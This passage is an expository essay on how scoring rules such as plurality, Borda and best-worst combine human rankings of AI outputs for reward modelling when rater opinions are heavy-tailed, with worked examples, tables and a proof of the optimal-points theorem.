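# Aggregating human ratings of AI outputs when rater opinions are heavy-tailed

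## What is being pooled, and what makes opinions heavy-tailed?

AI developers ask people to judge model outputs, and use the judgements to compare and train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, a developer fits a reward model (a model that scores outputs) to human judgements, then trains the main model to produce outputs that score highly. The many raters disagree, so the developer needs a rule for combining their judgements into one. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, offers many such rules, most of which began as ways of counting votes.

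Pooling gets harder when a few opinions are far stronger than the rest. Those opinions can deserve extra weight because they account for most of what the group stands to gain or lose, but they can also deserve less, for example when a rater has misread the scale or holds a view that almost nobody outside the panel shares. The right choice depends on whose judgement the developer wants to recover and on why those opinions are extreme.

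Suppose five raters read the same five answers to a prompt asking for a short toast for a sister's wedding. Answer A is a joke at the groom's expense, B is warm and plain, C is a poem, and D and E are competent but dull. Three raters like the joke best, and the other two find it insulting.

| Place | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Rater 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | A | A | C | C |
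| Second | B | B | B | B | B |
| Third | D | E | D | D | E |
| Fourth | C | C | C | E | D |
| Worst | E | D | E | A | A |

Each toast is an output, and the five that a rater ranks together form a slate. Datasets in which many people judge the same slate are rare. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes its preference dataset as the first with such overlap, with at least ten people judging each of 2,582 prompts.

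### Ratings, rankings and pairwise choices

With numerical ratings, each rater gives a number to each output. The 1,500 participants in PRISM, a dataset of conversations with chatbots, rated up to four opening answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The scores ran from 1 to 100, but the organisers hid them so that participants would not anchor on particular numbers (*PRISM-X*, 2026).

A rating carries some information about strength of opinion, provided that every step on the scale represents the same difference and means the same thing to every rater. Neither condition can be assumed. In *SHOE* (2026), annotators used common criteria to score the similarity of human–object interactions from 0 to 4, but one gave 0 more often than the others, another used 4 the most, and two kept near the middle. Rating scales of this general kind date from 1932, and *Quadratic voting in the wild*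 (Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues, 2017) cites long-standing doubts about their reliability and validity. It studies an alternative, quadratic voting, in which each respondent has a fixed budget to buy votes for or against each issue, and the cost rises with the square of the number bought.

A ranking keeps only the order of a rater's scores. Rater 4's ranking shows that the joke came last, but not by how much. The advantage is that a ranking isn't affected by how generous or strict a rater is, since adding ten points to every score leaves the order unchanged.

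Pairwise choices are simpler still, because the rater only picks the better of two outputs. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) notes that this is the typical form of data for reward models, and that developers often break rankings into pairs. Some datasets add a grade, such as "slightly better" or "significantly better". Grades recover part of the strength of the preference, but somebody must decide how much more the second label is worth than the first. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how the developers of Llama 2 set such margins by hand, at 3, 2, 1 and 0 for four grades, and proposes learning the boundaries between grades from the data instead.

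Better-or-worse labels don't record how much better one answer is than another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that fixing an obvious spelling mistake and removing dangerous medical advice would each make an answer win nearly every comparison against the uncorrected version, although the second improvement is worth vastly more. They also prove that no training method that sees only these labels can always find the preferred model. Their proof uses two models and two prompts, with one model doing better on the first prompt and the other on the second. Two people who agree on both comparisons may still prefer different models because they weigh the prompts differently. Their labels are identical, so the method must return the same model to both, and it will be wrong for one of them. The result concerns learning a single person's preferences, so it doesn't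 depend on disagreement between raters.

Their remedy was to ask five labellers how much they would pay for the better answer in each of more than 25,000 pairs. In one test, the labellers also said which of two models they preferred overall when the models differed on only three prompts. Training on the payments selected the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on the choices alone. The payments were hypothetical, so labellers could overstate them at no cost, but the results suggest that people's reports of how strongly they hold an opinion contain more signal than noise.

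### Opinions and scoring rules

All three forms of judgement can be compared if we assume that a number lies behind each of them. Let u<sub>ij</sub> be rater i's opinion of output j, meaning the number that would express how good the rater finds it. Halpern and colleagues likewise assume that each annotator has an unobserved reward function that generates their choices. The assumption is an idealisation. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, ask whether such "true" values correspond to anything real, given how much people's answers shift with circumstances. Even if they do, one person's choices determine the numbers only up to an added constant and a positive scale factor. We need a further assumption about how to compare people before we can claim that rater 4 dislikes the joke ten times as much as rater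 1 likes it.

When raters give only rankings, the simplest pooling rules are scoring rules. A scoring rule gives a fixed number of points to each place in the ranking and adds up each output's points across raters, and the output with the most points wins. By convention, first place here earns 1 point and last place earns 0. If every rater ranks every output, this convention doesn't change the order of the totals, because it only shifts and rescales all the points in the same way.

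Plurality counts only first places. Borda uses equal steps, which the textbook chapter *Aggregation* sets at m − 1 points for the top of m outputs, m − 2 for the next and so on down to 0. For five outputs, this rescales to 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0. The best-worst rule credits the first place, penalises the last and gives everything between the same score. It is the average of plurality and veto, which counts only last places. *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules*, by Boehmer, Bredereck and Peters, lists veto beside plurality and Borda. Borda and the best-worst rule are identical for three outputs (1, 0.5, 0) but differ for four or more.

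| Rule | Points by place | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | **3** | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Borda | 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0 | 3 | **3.75** | 2.75 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| Best-worst | 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 3 | 2.5 | **3.5** | 2 | 1.5 |

The joke wins under plurality, the plain toast under Borda and the poem under the best-worst rule. Any of the three may have the highest average opinion. If each rater's opinions run 2, 1, 0, −1, −2 from best to worst, the plain toast has the highest average, 1. If the poem's two admirers value it at 20 instead, the poem leads with 7.4. If only the joke's three admirers value it at 20, the joke leads with 11.2. The rankings are identical in all three cases. *Optimal Social Choice Functions* makes the general point that many sets of utilities fit the same rankings. Choosing how many points each place earns therefore means assuming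 how large the gaps between places usually are, and the best choice depends on the shape of the distribution of opinions.

Unlike the other two, Borda requires only pairwise tallies. Three raters prefer the joke to each of its four rivals, which gives it twelve wins, and dividing by four gives its Borda total of 3. The tallies don't show how often a rater put the joke last, so a developer who collects only scattered pairs lacks the information that the best-worst rule needs.

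### What makes a tail heavy

A distribution of opinions is heavy-tailed if values very far from the centre are much more common than under a normal distribution. (Mathematicians often apply a stricter test, a tail heavier than that of any exponential distribution.) For many such distributions the chance of exceeding a large value x shrinks like a power of x:

P(|X| > x) ≈ C / x<sup>ζ</sup>

The exponent ζ is the tail index, and a smaller index means a heavier tail. Doubling x makes values beyond x eight times rarer when the index is 3, but only twice as rare when it is 1. *Robust Inference on Income Inequality* (Ibragimov, Kattuman and Skrobotov, 2021) reports that the index is typically between 1.5 and 3 for incomes and about 1.5 for wealth.

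The table compares four standard distribution shapes that cover the range that matters for opinions, each scaled so that half of all opinions lie within one unit of the centre.

| Distribution | Tail index | Share beyond 5 units | Share beyond 10 units | Variance | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | infinite | 0.07% | 1 in 65 billion | finite | finite |
| Laplace | infinite | 3.1% | 0.1% | finite | finite |
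| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 3 | 3.1% | 0.5% | finite | finite |
| Cauchy | 1 | 12.6% | 6.3% | none | none |

The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak and tails that fall exponentially, more slowly than the normal's but faster than any power. *Adaptive Student's t-distribution with method of moments moving estimator* (2023) describes the Student t family, whose density falls as a power, with the degrees of freedom as the tail index. At 1 degree of freedom the t is the Cauchy distribution, and as the number grows it approaches the normal. Laplace opinions and t opinions with 3 degrees of freedom are equally common beyond five units, and the t opinions are almost five times as common beyond ten, so a panel of a few dozen raters has little chance of telling the two distributions apart.

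The tail index also determines which summaries of the population exist. Ibragimov and colleagues state that a moment of order p is finite only if the index exceeds p, so the variance is not finite when the index is 2 or less, and the mean is not finite when it is 1 or less. Any actual panel still has an average, but without a finite population mean, there is no such mean for that average to estimate. When the variance is finite, quadrupling the number of raters halves the typical error of the average. At an index of 1.5, halving the error takes eight times as many raters. If opinions follow a Cauchy distribution, adding raters does not help, because the average of a thousand draws is exactly as spread out as a single draw.

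### Where the tail sits

Opinions can be heavy-tailed across the outputs that one rater sees. Rater 4 may find four of the toasts about equally good and the joke appalling, so that one gap in the ranking accounts for nearly all the difference in this rater's opinions. Opinions can also be heavy-tailed across raters for one output, as when most people are mildly amused by the joke and a few are furious. Finally, raters can differ in how intensely they feel about everything, so that one person's likes and dislikes are all twenty times as large as another's.

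Raters can disagree strongly without their opinions being heavy-tailed. If half the raters score an output +1 and half score it −1 on a scale from −1 to +1, the variance is as large as the scale allows, but the ratings form two groups with no tail. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) accordingly distinguishes the variance of ratings from opposed stances and proposes a separate index for the latter.

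Differences in intensity are harder to spot. If each rater's opinions follow a normal distribution but the width varies from rater to rater, the pooled opinions follow a Student t distribution exactly when the widths have a suitable spread. *Background on real and complex elliptically symmetric distributions* (2025) places the Student t among the normal mixtures of this kind. A pooled histogram can therefore have heavy tails even when no individual rater's opinions do. Rankings remove differences in intensity altogether, because every rater assigns the same set of ranks. The common practice of dividing each rater's scores by their standard deviation also removes them. Correcting for generosity does not. For example, the model behind Community Notes, a system for pooling users' ratings of notes on social media posts, gives each rater a separate intercept, according to *Aggregation*, and an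 intercept moves a rater's scores up or down without changing their spread.

The best direct evidence on how opinions about AI outputs are distributed comes from the payments that Whitfill and Slocum collected, and it is evidence against heavy tails. The distribution had a single peak, and its tails fell faster than the exponential tails of the logistic distribution. But before drawing the histogram, Whitfill and Slocum divided each labeller's figures by that labeller's standard deviation, which removed any difference in intensity between the five labellers. Five people are also too few to show a tail across raters.

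### Strong opinion or mistake

An extreme score may reflect an extreme opinion or a mistake with the slider. Having the same person rate the same thing twice is one way to tell them apart. Chatbots in PRISM sometimes returned identical answers within one conversation, and *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) uses 44 such cases, in which a participant's scores for identical answers differed by 5.8 points on average. Scores from different participants for the same answer varied more, so much of the variation between people is opinion. The standard deviation of the repeat differences, 9.3, is larger than their mean, which suggests that a few repeat scores were far apart and that rating error may also be heavy-tailed.

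Raters agree less with their own earlier scores when the gap between ratings is longer. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one rater rescored a subset of the images after six months. The two sets of scores had a weighted kappa of 0.54 (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), though most changes were to a neighbouring score. Repetition also cannot catch every error, because someone who reads the scale upside down will do so both times.

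Researchers have tended to be too quick to call extreme ratings mistakes. *Collective Human Opinions in Semantic Textual Similarity* (2023) reports that researchers studying sentence similarity usually attribute an outlying label to an inattentive rater, yet disagreement persisted under tighter quality control. An extreme rating can also be a deliberate exaggeration, which is neither a mistake nor an honest opinion. Conitzer and colleagues describe a hypothetical rater who thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10, expects two others to give it 6, and enters 0 to lower the average from 5 to 4.

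### Why a bounded scale hides the tail

Ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 always have finite variance, however heavy-tailed the opinions behind them, because the scale is bounded. In the standard statistical model of graded answers, which Afsharrad and colleagues adapt to pairwise grades, a latent score can be any real number, and a few thresholds divide the number line into grades. The lowest and highest grades each cover an unbounded range, so even the most extreme scores are recorded as one of these two grades.

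If the thresholds of a 1-to-5 scale are at −3, −1, 1 and 3, in the units of the table of distributions, the two end grades together receive about 4% of ratings when opinions are normal and about 20% when they are Cauchy. An opinion of 4 and an opinion of 400 both count as a 5. A large share of end grades doesn't prove that opinions are heavy-tailed. If the outer thresholds are moved in to ±1.88, normal opinions produce the same five percentages that the Cauchy opinions did. Since nobody knows where raters place their thresholds, the grades alone cannot reveal the shape of opinion about an output. A finer slider adds detail in the middle of the scale but not at the ends.

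Survey respondents often bunch at the ends of a scale, but how often they do so depends partly on custom. Human peer reviewers of scientific papers gave scores of 1–2 or 9–10 on a ten-point scale less than 3% of the time, according to *PRAIB* (2026). Reviewers might seldom hold extreme opinions, or they might consider it bad form to give extreme scores.

### Whose judgement, and of what kind

In the wedding toast example, let's say raters 1 to 3 value the joke at 2, raters 4 and 5 value it at −20, and all five value the plain toast at 1. If the aim is to find these five raters' average opinion, the joke scores −6.8 and the plain toast wins easily. This result depends on the two extreme opinions, so a rule that reduces their influence gives the wrong answer.

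If the aim is the average opinion of a wider population, the five are only a sample. Conitzer and colleagues draw this distinction between the people a developer asks and everyone the system affects. If only one person in fifty outside the panel is offended and values the joke at −20, while the others value it at 2, its average there is 1.56 and it beats the plain toast. Two offended raters out of five are weak evidence about that proportion, and nearly all the uncertainty in the result comes from them.

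A developer might instead want the typical opinion, meaning the median. The median opinion is 2 for the joke and 1 for the plain toast, so the joke wins. It would still win if the offended raters' opinions were −2,000 instead of −20. People will disagree about whether this protects against fanatics or ignores how badly some people are hurt.

The remaining target is a shared standard of quality, where each output has one true value that raters report with error. On this view, the two ratings of −20 are bad measurements and should be discounted. Halpern and colleagues find the same assumption in standard training from human feedback, which treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a common truth. The assumption is reasonable when raters check a sum, but hard to defend when they rate a joke about the groom, because the offended raters may have understood the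 joke well.

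## Which points for each place best recover the raters' own average opinion?

Suppose a developer has only the panel's rankings and wants the output with the highest average opinion among those raters. As in the wedding toast example, the same rankings can fit different winners, so no rule can be right every time. But if we assume something about how opinions are distributed, we can work out which output has the highest *expected* average given the rankings. *On the Justice of Decision Rules* (Apesteguia, Ballester and Ferrer, 2011) proves that if all opinions are independent draws from one distribution, the best rule of any kind is a scoring rule, and shows how to calculate its points.

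### The theorem and its proof

Take n raters and m outputs, and let every opinion u<sub>ij</sub> be an independent draw from the same distribution, with a finite mean. Sort one rater's m opinions from highest to lowest. The sorted values are the order statistics. Write e<sub>k</sub> for the expected value of the kth highest, so that e<sub>1</sub> is what a rater's favourite is worth on average and e<sub>m</sub> is what the least favourite is worth. The theorem gives kth place

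s<sub>k</sub> = (e<sub>k</sub> − e<sub>m</sub>) / (e<sub>1</sub> − e<sub>m</sub>)

points, and the output with the most points has the highest expected average opinion. The proof takes five steps.

1. The rule sees only the rankings. For each possible set of rankings, it does best by picking the output whose average opinion has the highest expected value given those rankings.
2. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so we can treat each rater separately and add up the results.
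3. Raters are independent, so the other raters' rankings carry no information about rater i's opinions. Only rater i's own ranking matters.
4. All of rater i's opinions come from the same distribution, so knowing which output came kth tells us nothing about the size of the kth highest opinion. If output j is in kth place, its expected opinion is e<sub>k</sub>.
5. Let N<sub>jk</sub> be the number of raters who put output j in kth place. The expected average opinion of j is then (N<sub>j1</sub>e<sub>1</sub> + … + N<sub>jm</sub>e<sub>m</sub>) / n. This is a scoring rule with points e<sub>k</sub>, and rescaling the points to run from 1 to 0 leaves the winner unchanged.

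For a panel of any size, the scoring rule therefore does at least as well as any other method that uses only the rankings, including methods based on pairwise majorities. The proof doesn't cover methods that also use ratings.

With only two outputs, the best points are 1 for first place and 0 for second, whatever the distribution of rater opinions. The output that most raters prefer has the highest expected average opinion. *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation* (Gonczarowski, Kehne and colleagues, 2023) also proves this.

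The simplest case with more outputs is a uniform distribution. Five random points on a scale from 0 to 1 divide it into six stretches of equal expected length, so the expected order statistics are 5/6, 4/6, 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6. These are equally spaced, so Borda is the best rule. According to *Optimal Social Choice Functions*, Weber (1978) had already shown in *Comparison of Public Choice Systems* that Borda is the best scoring rule for uniform opinions as the number of voters grows without limit. The later theorem covers every rule and any number of voters.

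### Points for five outputs

The table gives the optimal points for nine distributions. In the first, half of all opinions are +1 and half are −1, with negligible differences within each half to break ties. The exponential and Pareto distributions have a long tail only on the side of strong liking. The last row reverses the Pareto distribution, so the long tail consists of strong dislikes.

| Opinions | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
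|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal camps | 1 | 0.833 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0 |
| Uniform (Borda) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Normal | 1 | 0.713 | 0.5 | 0.287 | 0 |
| Logistic | 1 | 0.700 | 0.5 | 0.300 | 0 |
| Laplace | 1 | 0.680 | 0.5 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Student t, 2 degrees of freedom | 1 | 0.643 | 0.5 | 0.357 | 0 |
| Exponential | 1 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Pareto, index 1.5 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0 |
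| Pareto, index 1.5, reversed | 1 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0 |

Some rows are easy to check by hand. For exponential opinions, the expected gaps between neighbouring places are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 from the top down. All four gaps total 25/12 and the lower three total 13/12, so second place gets (13/12)/(25/12) = 13/25 = 0.52. For the t distribution, the expected order statistics are proportional to 7, 2, 0, −2 and −7, so second place gets (2 + 7)/(7 + 7) = 9/14.

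To see why the tail has this effect, consider a threshold x and count how many of a rater's five opinions exceed it. The expected gap between kth place and the next is

e<sub>k</sub> − e<sub>k+1</sub> = ∫ P(exactly k of the m opinions exceed x) dx.

A single opinion has a small chance p of exceeding a value x far out in the upper tail. Among five opinions, the chance that exactly one exceeds x is about 5p, and the chance that exactly two do is about 10p². When p is 1 in 1,000, exactly one is about 500 times as likely as exactly two. A long upper tail therefore adds a lot to the gap between first and second place and almost nothing to the other gaps. A long lower tail does the same for the gap between fourth and fifth.

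Heavy tails on both sides move the points towards the best-worst rule. A heavy upper tail alone moves them towards plurality, and a heavy lower tail alone moves them towards veto, which counts only last places. In this table, the direction of the tail matters more than its weight, since second place earns 0.22 under one Pareto distribution and 0.97 under its mirror image. A developer who knows only that opinions are heavy-tailed therefore can't choose between these rules. Last places carry most of the information when most answers to a prompt are acceptable and an occasional one is appalling, while first places carry most of it when most answers are dull and an occasional one is brilliant.

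Polarised opinions need the opposite adjustment from the one for two-sided heavy tails. With two equal camps, the largest steps in points are in the middle of the ranking, because that is where a rater is most likely to cross from one camp to the other. The points in this row are also used in binomial voting, which Gonczarowski and colleagues propose for when the distribution is unknown.

With three outputs and a symmetric distribution of opinions, second place earns exactly 0.5 however heavy the tails are, provided that the mean exists. The three expected order statistics add up to three times the mean, and by symmetry the highest and lowest are equally far from it, so the middle one equals the mean. Borda and the best-worst rule both give these points. Apesteguia and colleagues state the Borda result for symmetric distributions, but their formula for exponential opinions gives second place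 1/3, so asymmetry changes the points even with three outputs. With four outputs, Borda gives second place 0.667, while the best value is 0.644 for normal opinions and 0.6 for t opinions with 2 degrees of freedom.

### Ten raters and two good outputs

In this example, the choice of points changes which of five outputs wins. The raters disagree about output A, but all of them rank output B second or third. The other three outputs share the remaining places about evenly, and none comes close to winning.

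| Output | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| The other three together | 5 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 10 |

Under Borda, A earns 5 × 1 + 5 × 0.25 = 6.25 points and B earns 7 × 0.75 + 3 × 0.5 = 6.75.

| Points optimal for | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal camps | 5.83 | **7.33** |
| Uniform (Borda) | 6.25 | **6.75** |
| Normal | 6.44 | **6.49** |
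| Logistic | **6.50** | 6.40 |
| Laplace | **6.60** | 6.26 |
| Student t, 2 degrees of freedom | **6.79** | 6.00 |
| Exponential | **5.60** | 4.48 |
| Pareto, index 1.5 | **5.17** | 1.82 |
| Pareto, index 1.5, reversed | 8.89 | **9.49** |

Under a symmetric distribution, A wins if second place is worth less than 0.708. The second-place values for the normal and logistic distributions fall on either side of that threshold, although the two distributions look almost alike on a histogram. Comparing A and B directly doesn't decide the winner either, since five raters prefer each.

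To see how much the choice between A and B matters, we can convert the points into expected opinions, again scaled so that half of all opinions lie within one unit of the centre. If opinions are normal, B's expected average is 0.02 units higher than A's. If they follow the t distribution, which is heavy-tailed on both sides, A's is 0.47 units higher. On this panel, wrongly choosing B would therefore lower the expected average opinion by more than twenty times as much as wrongly choosing A.

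A's advantage depends on no rater having put it last. If the five raters who placed A fourth had swapped it with their fifth-place output, A would earn exactly 5 points under every symmetric distribution in the table. B would then win under all of them, because its total is never below 6. Heavy tails favour a divisive output only when the raters who like it feel more strongly than those who don't. A benefits because the raters who disliked it placed it fourth out of five, which usually reflects a mild opinion.

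### Does the best-worst rule solve the Cauchy case?

Apesteguia and colleagues remark that when opinions follow a Cauchy distribution, the optimal rule tends to separate only the best output, the worst and the rest. The theorem does not apply to that case, so this remark does not prove that the best-worst rule is right for very heavy tails.

The theorem assumes opinions between 0 and 1, which excludes both the normal and Cauchy distributions. It still holds for the normal distribution, because the proof needs only a finite mean. None of a rater's m opinions can exceed the sum of their absolute values in size, so if the mean is finite, every e<sub>k</sub> is finite too. The Cauchy distribution has no mean, and its expected highest opinion is infinite, so the formula for second place divides one infinite quantity by another.

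The expected average opinion itself no longer ranks the outputs. In the panel of ten, A has some first places and no last places, so its expected average is infinite. An output with one first place and nine fourth places would tie with A, because its expected average would also be infinite. For an output with both first and last places, the expected average is undefined. The inner places do have finite expected values, and in the same units as before, the second highest of five Cauchy opinions has one of about 1.16.

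We can rescue the calculation by capping opinions. Suppose that no opinion counts for more than a fixed number of units in either direction. The five steps of the proof still work with the capped opinions, and they give these points for second place:

| Cap, in units | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points for second place | 0.645 | 0.580 | 0.553 | 0.527 |

As the cap goes to infinity, the points approach those of the best-worst rule, with 0.5. They do so slowly, because each tenfold increase in the cap adds only about 3.7 units to the expected highest opinion. With a cap of 10, the points are practically the same as those for the t distribution with 2 degrees of freedom. So even for Cauchy opinions, the best-worst rule is right only if an opinion a million times stronger than a typical one should count a million times as much.

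Another option is to choose the rule most likely to pick the output with the highest actual average. This probability exists even for Cauchy opinions. Apesteguia and colleagues tested this criterion on uniform, normal and exponential opinions, simulating more than 3.8 million panels for each combination of distribution and panel size. The points from the theorem did best among those they tried, but they did not simulate Cauchy opinions.

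The two criteria can also disagree slightly. Suppose two raters with uniform opinions rank three outputs in opposite orders. Borda ties all three, and all three have the same expected average, but the middle output has a 0.30 probability of having the highest actual average, compared with 0.35 for each of the others.

### What if some outputs are better than others?

The theorem assumes that, before seeing any rankings, we expect the same from each output and every ranking is equally likely. *Optimal Social Choice Functions* partly relaxes this, requiring only that the raters are independent of each other and that relabelling the outputs would leave the distribution of a rater's opinions unchanged. One rater's opinions of different outputs may therefore be related, for example because some raters are generous throughout or feel strongly about everything. The best rule is still a scoring rule,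 and the points for kth place are the expected opinion of an output that a rater ranks kth.

The paper proves this differently, using Young's theorem that scoring rules are the only voting rules with four properties. They treat all voters alike and all alternatives alike. If two separate groups choose the same winner, the combined group chooses it too, and a small group can't overturn the clear choice of a sufficiently large one. Picking the alternative with the highest expected total has all four properties, because expected totals add up across groups.

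The best points depend on whether intensity varies between raters or between individual opinions. Suppose each rater's opinions are normally distributed, but some raters feel everything more strongly than others, with intensities spread so that the pooled opinions follow a t distribution with 2 degrees of freedom. A rater who is three times as intense has gaps three times as large at every place. Averaging over raters multiplies all the gaps by the same factor, so the best points are still the normal ones, with 0.713 for second place. If intensity instead varied independently from one opinion to the next, the best value for second place would be 0.643. The pooled histograms are identical in the two cases, but B wins on the panel of ten in the first case and A wins in the second. To choose the points, a developer needs to know the typical gaps *within* a rater's slate, which a histogram of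 everyone's opinions doesn't show.

Both versions of the theorem still imply that every ranking is equally likely. *Optimal Social Choice Functions* calls this assumption unrealistic, and the panel of ten illustrates why. If all rankings were equally likely, the chance that all ten raters would put B second or third would be about 1 in 10,000. Their rankings suggest that B is a reliably decent output.

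The assumption that every ranking is equally likely matters less than it seems to. The proof works without it as long as a rater's expected opinion of the output they rank kth is the same whichever output that is and however the other raters rank the outputs. The points are then right for any set of rankings, including one where everybody agrees.

Even this weaker condition can fail. Suppose opinions of the joke about the groom have a standard deviation of 3, opinions of the plain toast have a standard deviation of 1, and both are normal with a mean of 0. Raters who prefer the joke value it at 2.27 on average, while raters who prefer the plain toast value the toast at only 0.25. A first place for the joke reflects a much stronger opinion, but a scoring rule has to give both first places the same points. The error can also go the other way. If one answer is broken and every rater puts it far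 below the rest, a last place for that answer means something different than it would for any other.

*Optimal Social Choice Functions* drops the assumption and chooses the points using a sample of panels whose opinions are known. Without the assumption, scoring rules are no longer guaranteed to be the best rules, but a developer can still look for the best scoring rule.

### How much do the wrong points cost?

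Weber compared rules by their effectiveness, which is the expected gain from using a rule instead of picking a candidate output at random, divided by the gain from always picking the one with the highest total opinion. He defined it as the limit of this ratio in large groups. endolith, in *Some quotes from Weber (1978) "Comparison of Public Choice Systems"*, transcribes the results for uniform opinions. With five candidates, plurality is 64.55% effective and Borda 91.29%. With ten, plurality drops to 49.79% and Borda rises to 95.35%. Borda's effectiveness with m candidates is √(m/(m + 1)), so it approaches 100% as candidates are added.

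With three candidates, one of Weber's systems does slightly better than Borda, at 87.5% against 86.6%. In this system, each voter casts one vote, either for a candidate or against one. Which kind they cast depends on whether they rate the middle candidate closer to the best or to the worst. A ranking doesn't record that, so the result doesn't contradict the theorem, but it does show that even one extra bit of information about strength of opinion can be more useful than a full ranking.

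Weber's measure can also be used to calculate how much of the gain is lost by choosing the wrong points. In a large group where every ranking is equally likely, the share of the best scoring rule's gain that a rule keeps equals the correlation between its points and the optimal points across places. For plurality under uniform opinions, the correlation is 0.707, which matches Weber's 64.55 divided by 91.29. For five outputs, the shares are as follows.

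| Opinions | Borda | Best-worst | Plurality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 100% | 89% | 71% |
| Normal | 99.8% | 92% | 73% |
| Student t, 2 degrees of freedom | 98% | 96% | 76% |
| Exponential | 96% | 89% | 87% |
| Pareto, index 1.5 | 83% | 85% | 98% |

Borda is close to the best choice when the distribution is symmetric. It loses only 2% of the gain when opinions follow a t distribution with infinite variance, and it can't lose more than 11% however heavy two equal tails become, because its correlation with the best-worst rule is 89%. With one-sided tails, Borda can lose 17% or more. These losses are averages over all possible rankings. Most panels produce the same winner under every sensible set of points, and the losses are concentrated in panels like the one with A and B.

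The bigger problem with heavy tails is that rankings omit how strong each opinion is. The best scoring rule for five outputs is 91% effective for uniform opinions, 89% for normal, 84% for Laplace and 82% for exponential. When the variance is infinite, effectiveness falls towards zero as the number of raters grows. The best output then often owes its lead to a few very strong opinions, and a ranking records each of these only as a first place. With Pareto opinions of index 1.5, a thousandfold increase in the number of raters divides the gain from knowing everyone's opinions by about 10, but divides the gain from the best scoring rule by about 32. No choice of points can fix this, so a developer who expects tails that heavy and wants the panel's true average needs some measure of intensity as well as the rankings.

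### Does the rule matter in large groups?

Several results seem to suggest that the choice of rule matters little when a developer has enough raters. *Optimal Voting* (Armstrong and Mattei, 2026) shows that, under the assumptions of *Optimal Social Choice Functions*, the raters' expected average opinion of the winner converges to the same value under every rule as the number of raters, n, grows. The differences between rules shrink in proportion to 1/√n. With five outputs and opinions distributed uniformly from 0 to 100, that expected average is about 0.9 points higher under Borda than under plurality with 100 raters, and about 0.09 points higher with 10,000.

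The rules converge because the assumptions make no output better than another. As the panel grows, the law of large numbers pulls all the outputs' averages towards the same value, so a random pick becomes almost as good as the best one. A small percentage loss can therefore be misleading. *Optimal Social Choice Functions* simulated 1,000 panels with uniform opinions for each of several panel sizes, and found that the best output's total was on average less than 1% higher than that of Borda's winner. But when every output's average is close to the middle of the scale, even a poor rule loses only a small percentage of the total. Weber's measure avoids this problem by subtracting what a random pick would achieve.

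The effect of the choice of points doesn't shrink relative to the gain that remains. Armstrong and Mattei multiply the difference between two rules by √n so that it doesn't vanish in the limit, and prove that only one set of points is then optimal, up to shifting and rescaling. Their proof covers a family of welfare measures that includes the average. For the geometric mean, which gives less weight to very high opinions, the optimal points are the expected logarithms of the order statistics. The logarithm of a Pareto variable is exponential, so for Pareto opinions with index 3, second place earns 0.52 under the geometric mean, compared with 0.39 under the average. The best points therefore depend on how much an intense opinion ought to count as well as on the tails.

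Bednay, Fleiner and Tasnádi, in *An indifference result for social choice rules in large societies*, reach a conclusion that sounds even stronger, but they use a different measure. They judge rules that return a full ranking by the average distance between that ranking and the voters' rankings. One such distance counts the pairs of alternatives that two rankings put in opposite orders. If voters are independent and all rankings are equally likely, the expected distances for all rules that treat voters alike converge to the same value as the number of voters grows. They suggest that this favours plurality, because it is so simple.

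The result covers even a rule that ignores the voters and returns the same ranking every time. When all rankings are equally common, any ranking disagrees with the average voter on half of all pairs, so there is no consensus to recover. The result concerns distances between rankings, so it has no bearing on whether the winner has the highest average opinion. When some rankings are more common than others, Bednay and colleagues prove only that a rule's expected distance lies between those of the best and worst fixed rankings, which can be far apart.

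Armstrong and Mattei cite Pivato as showing that Borda is highly likely to pick the output with the highest total opinion under a range of distributions. The basic reason is again the law of large numbers. If one output is better by a fixed margin, and the points match the expected opinion at each place, each output's average points converge to its average opinion as the group grows, so a large enough group will almost certainly identify the best one.

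The condition about matching points is essential because more raters average out chance variation but don't correct a mistaken assumption about the gaps between places. If each rater on the panel of ten were replaced by a thousand people who gave the same ranking, every total would be a thousand times larger, so B would still win under Borda and A would still win under the t points. If opinions at each place follow the t distribution, A's average would almost certainly be about 0.47 units higher than B's, so Borda would still pick the wrong one.

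## Which points work best when the raters are a sample, or their extremes are error?

The best-worst rule and the t points are designed to estimate the panel's average opinion. A developer often wants to know instead which output a wider public would prefer, or which is better by a shared standard. A rater's extreme opinion then matters only as evidence, and it may reflect who happened to join the panel or a slip with the slider. For this purpose, heavy tails are usually a reason to give first and last places less weight.

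### The location-shift model

Suppose that rater i's opinion of output j is

u<sub>ij</sub> = q<sub>j</sub> + ε<sub>ij</sub>

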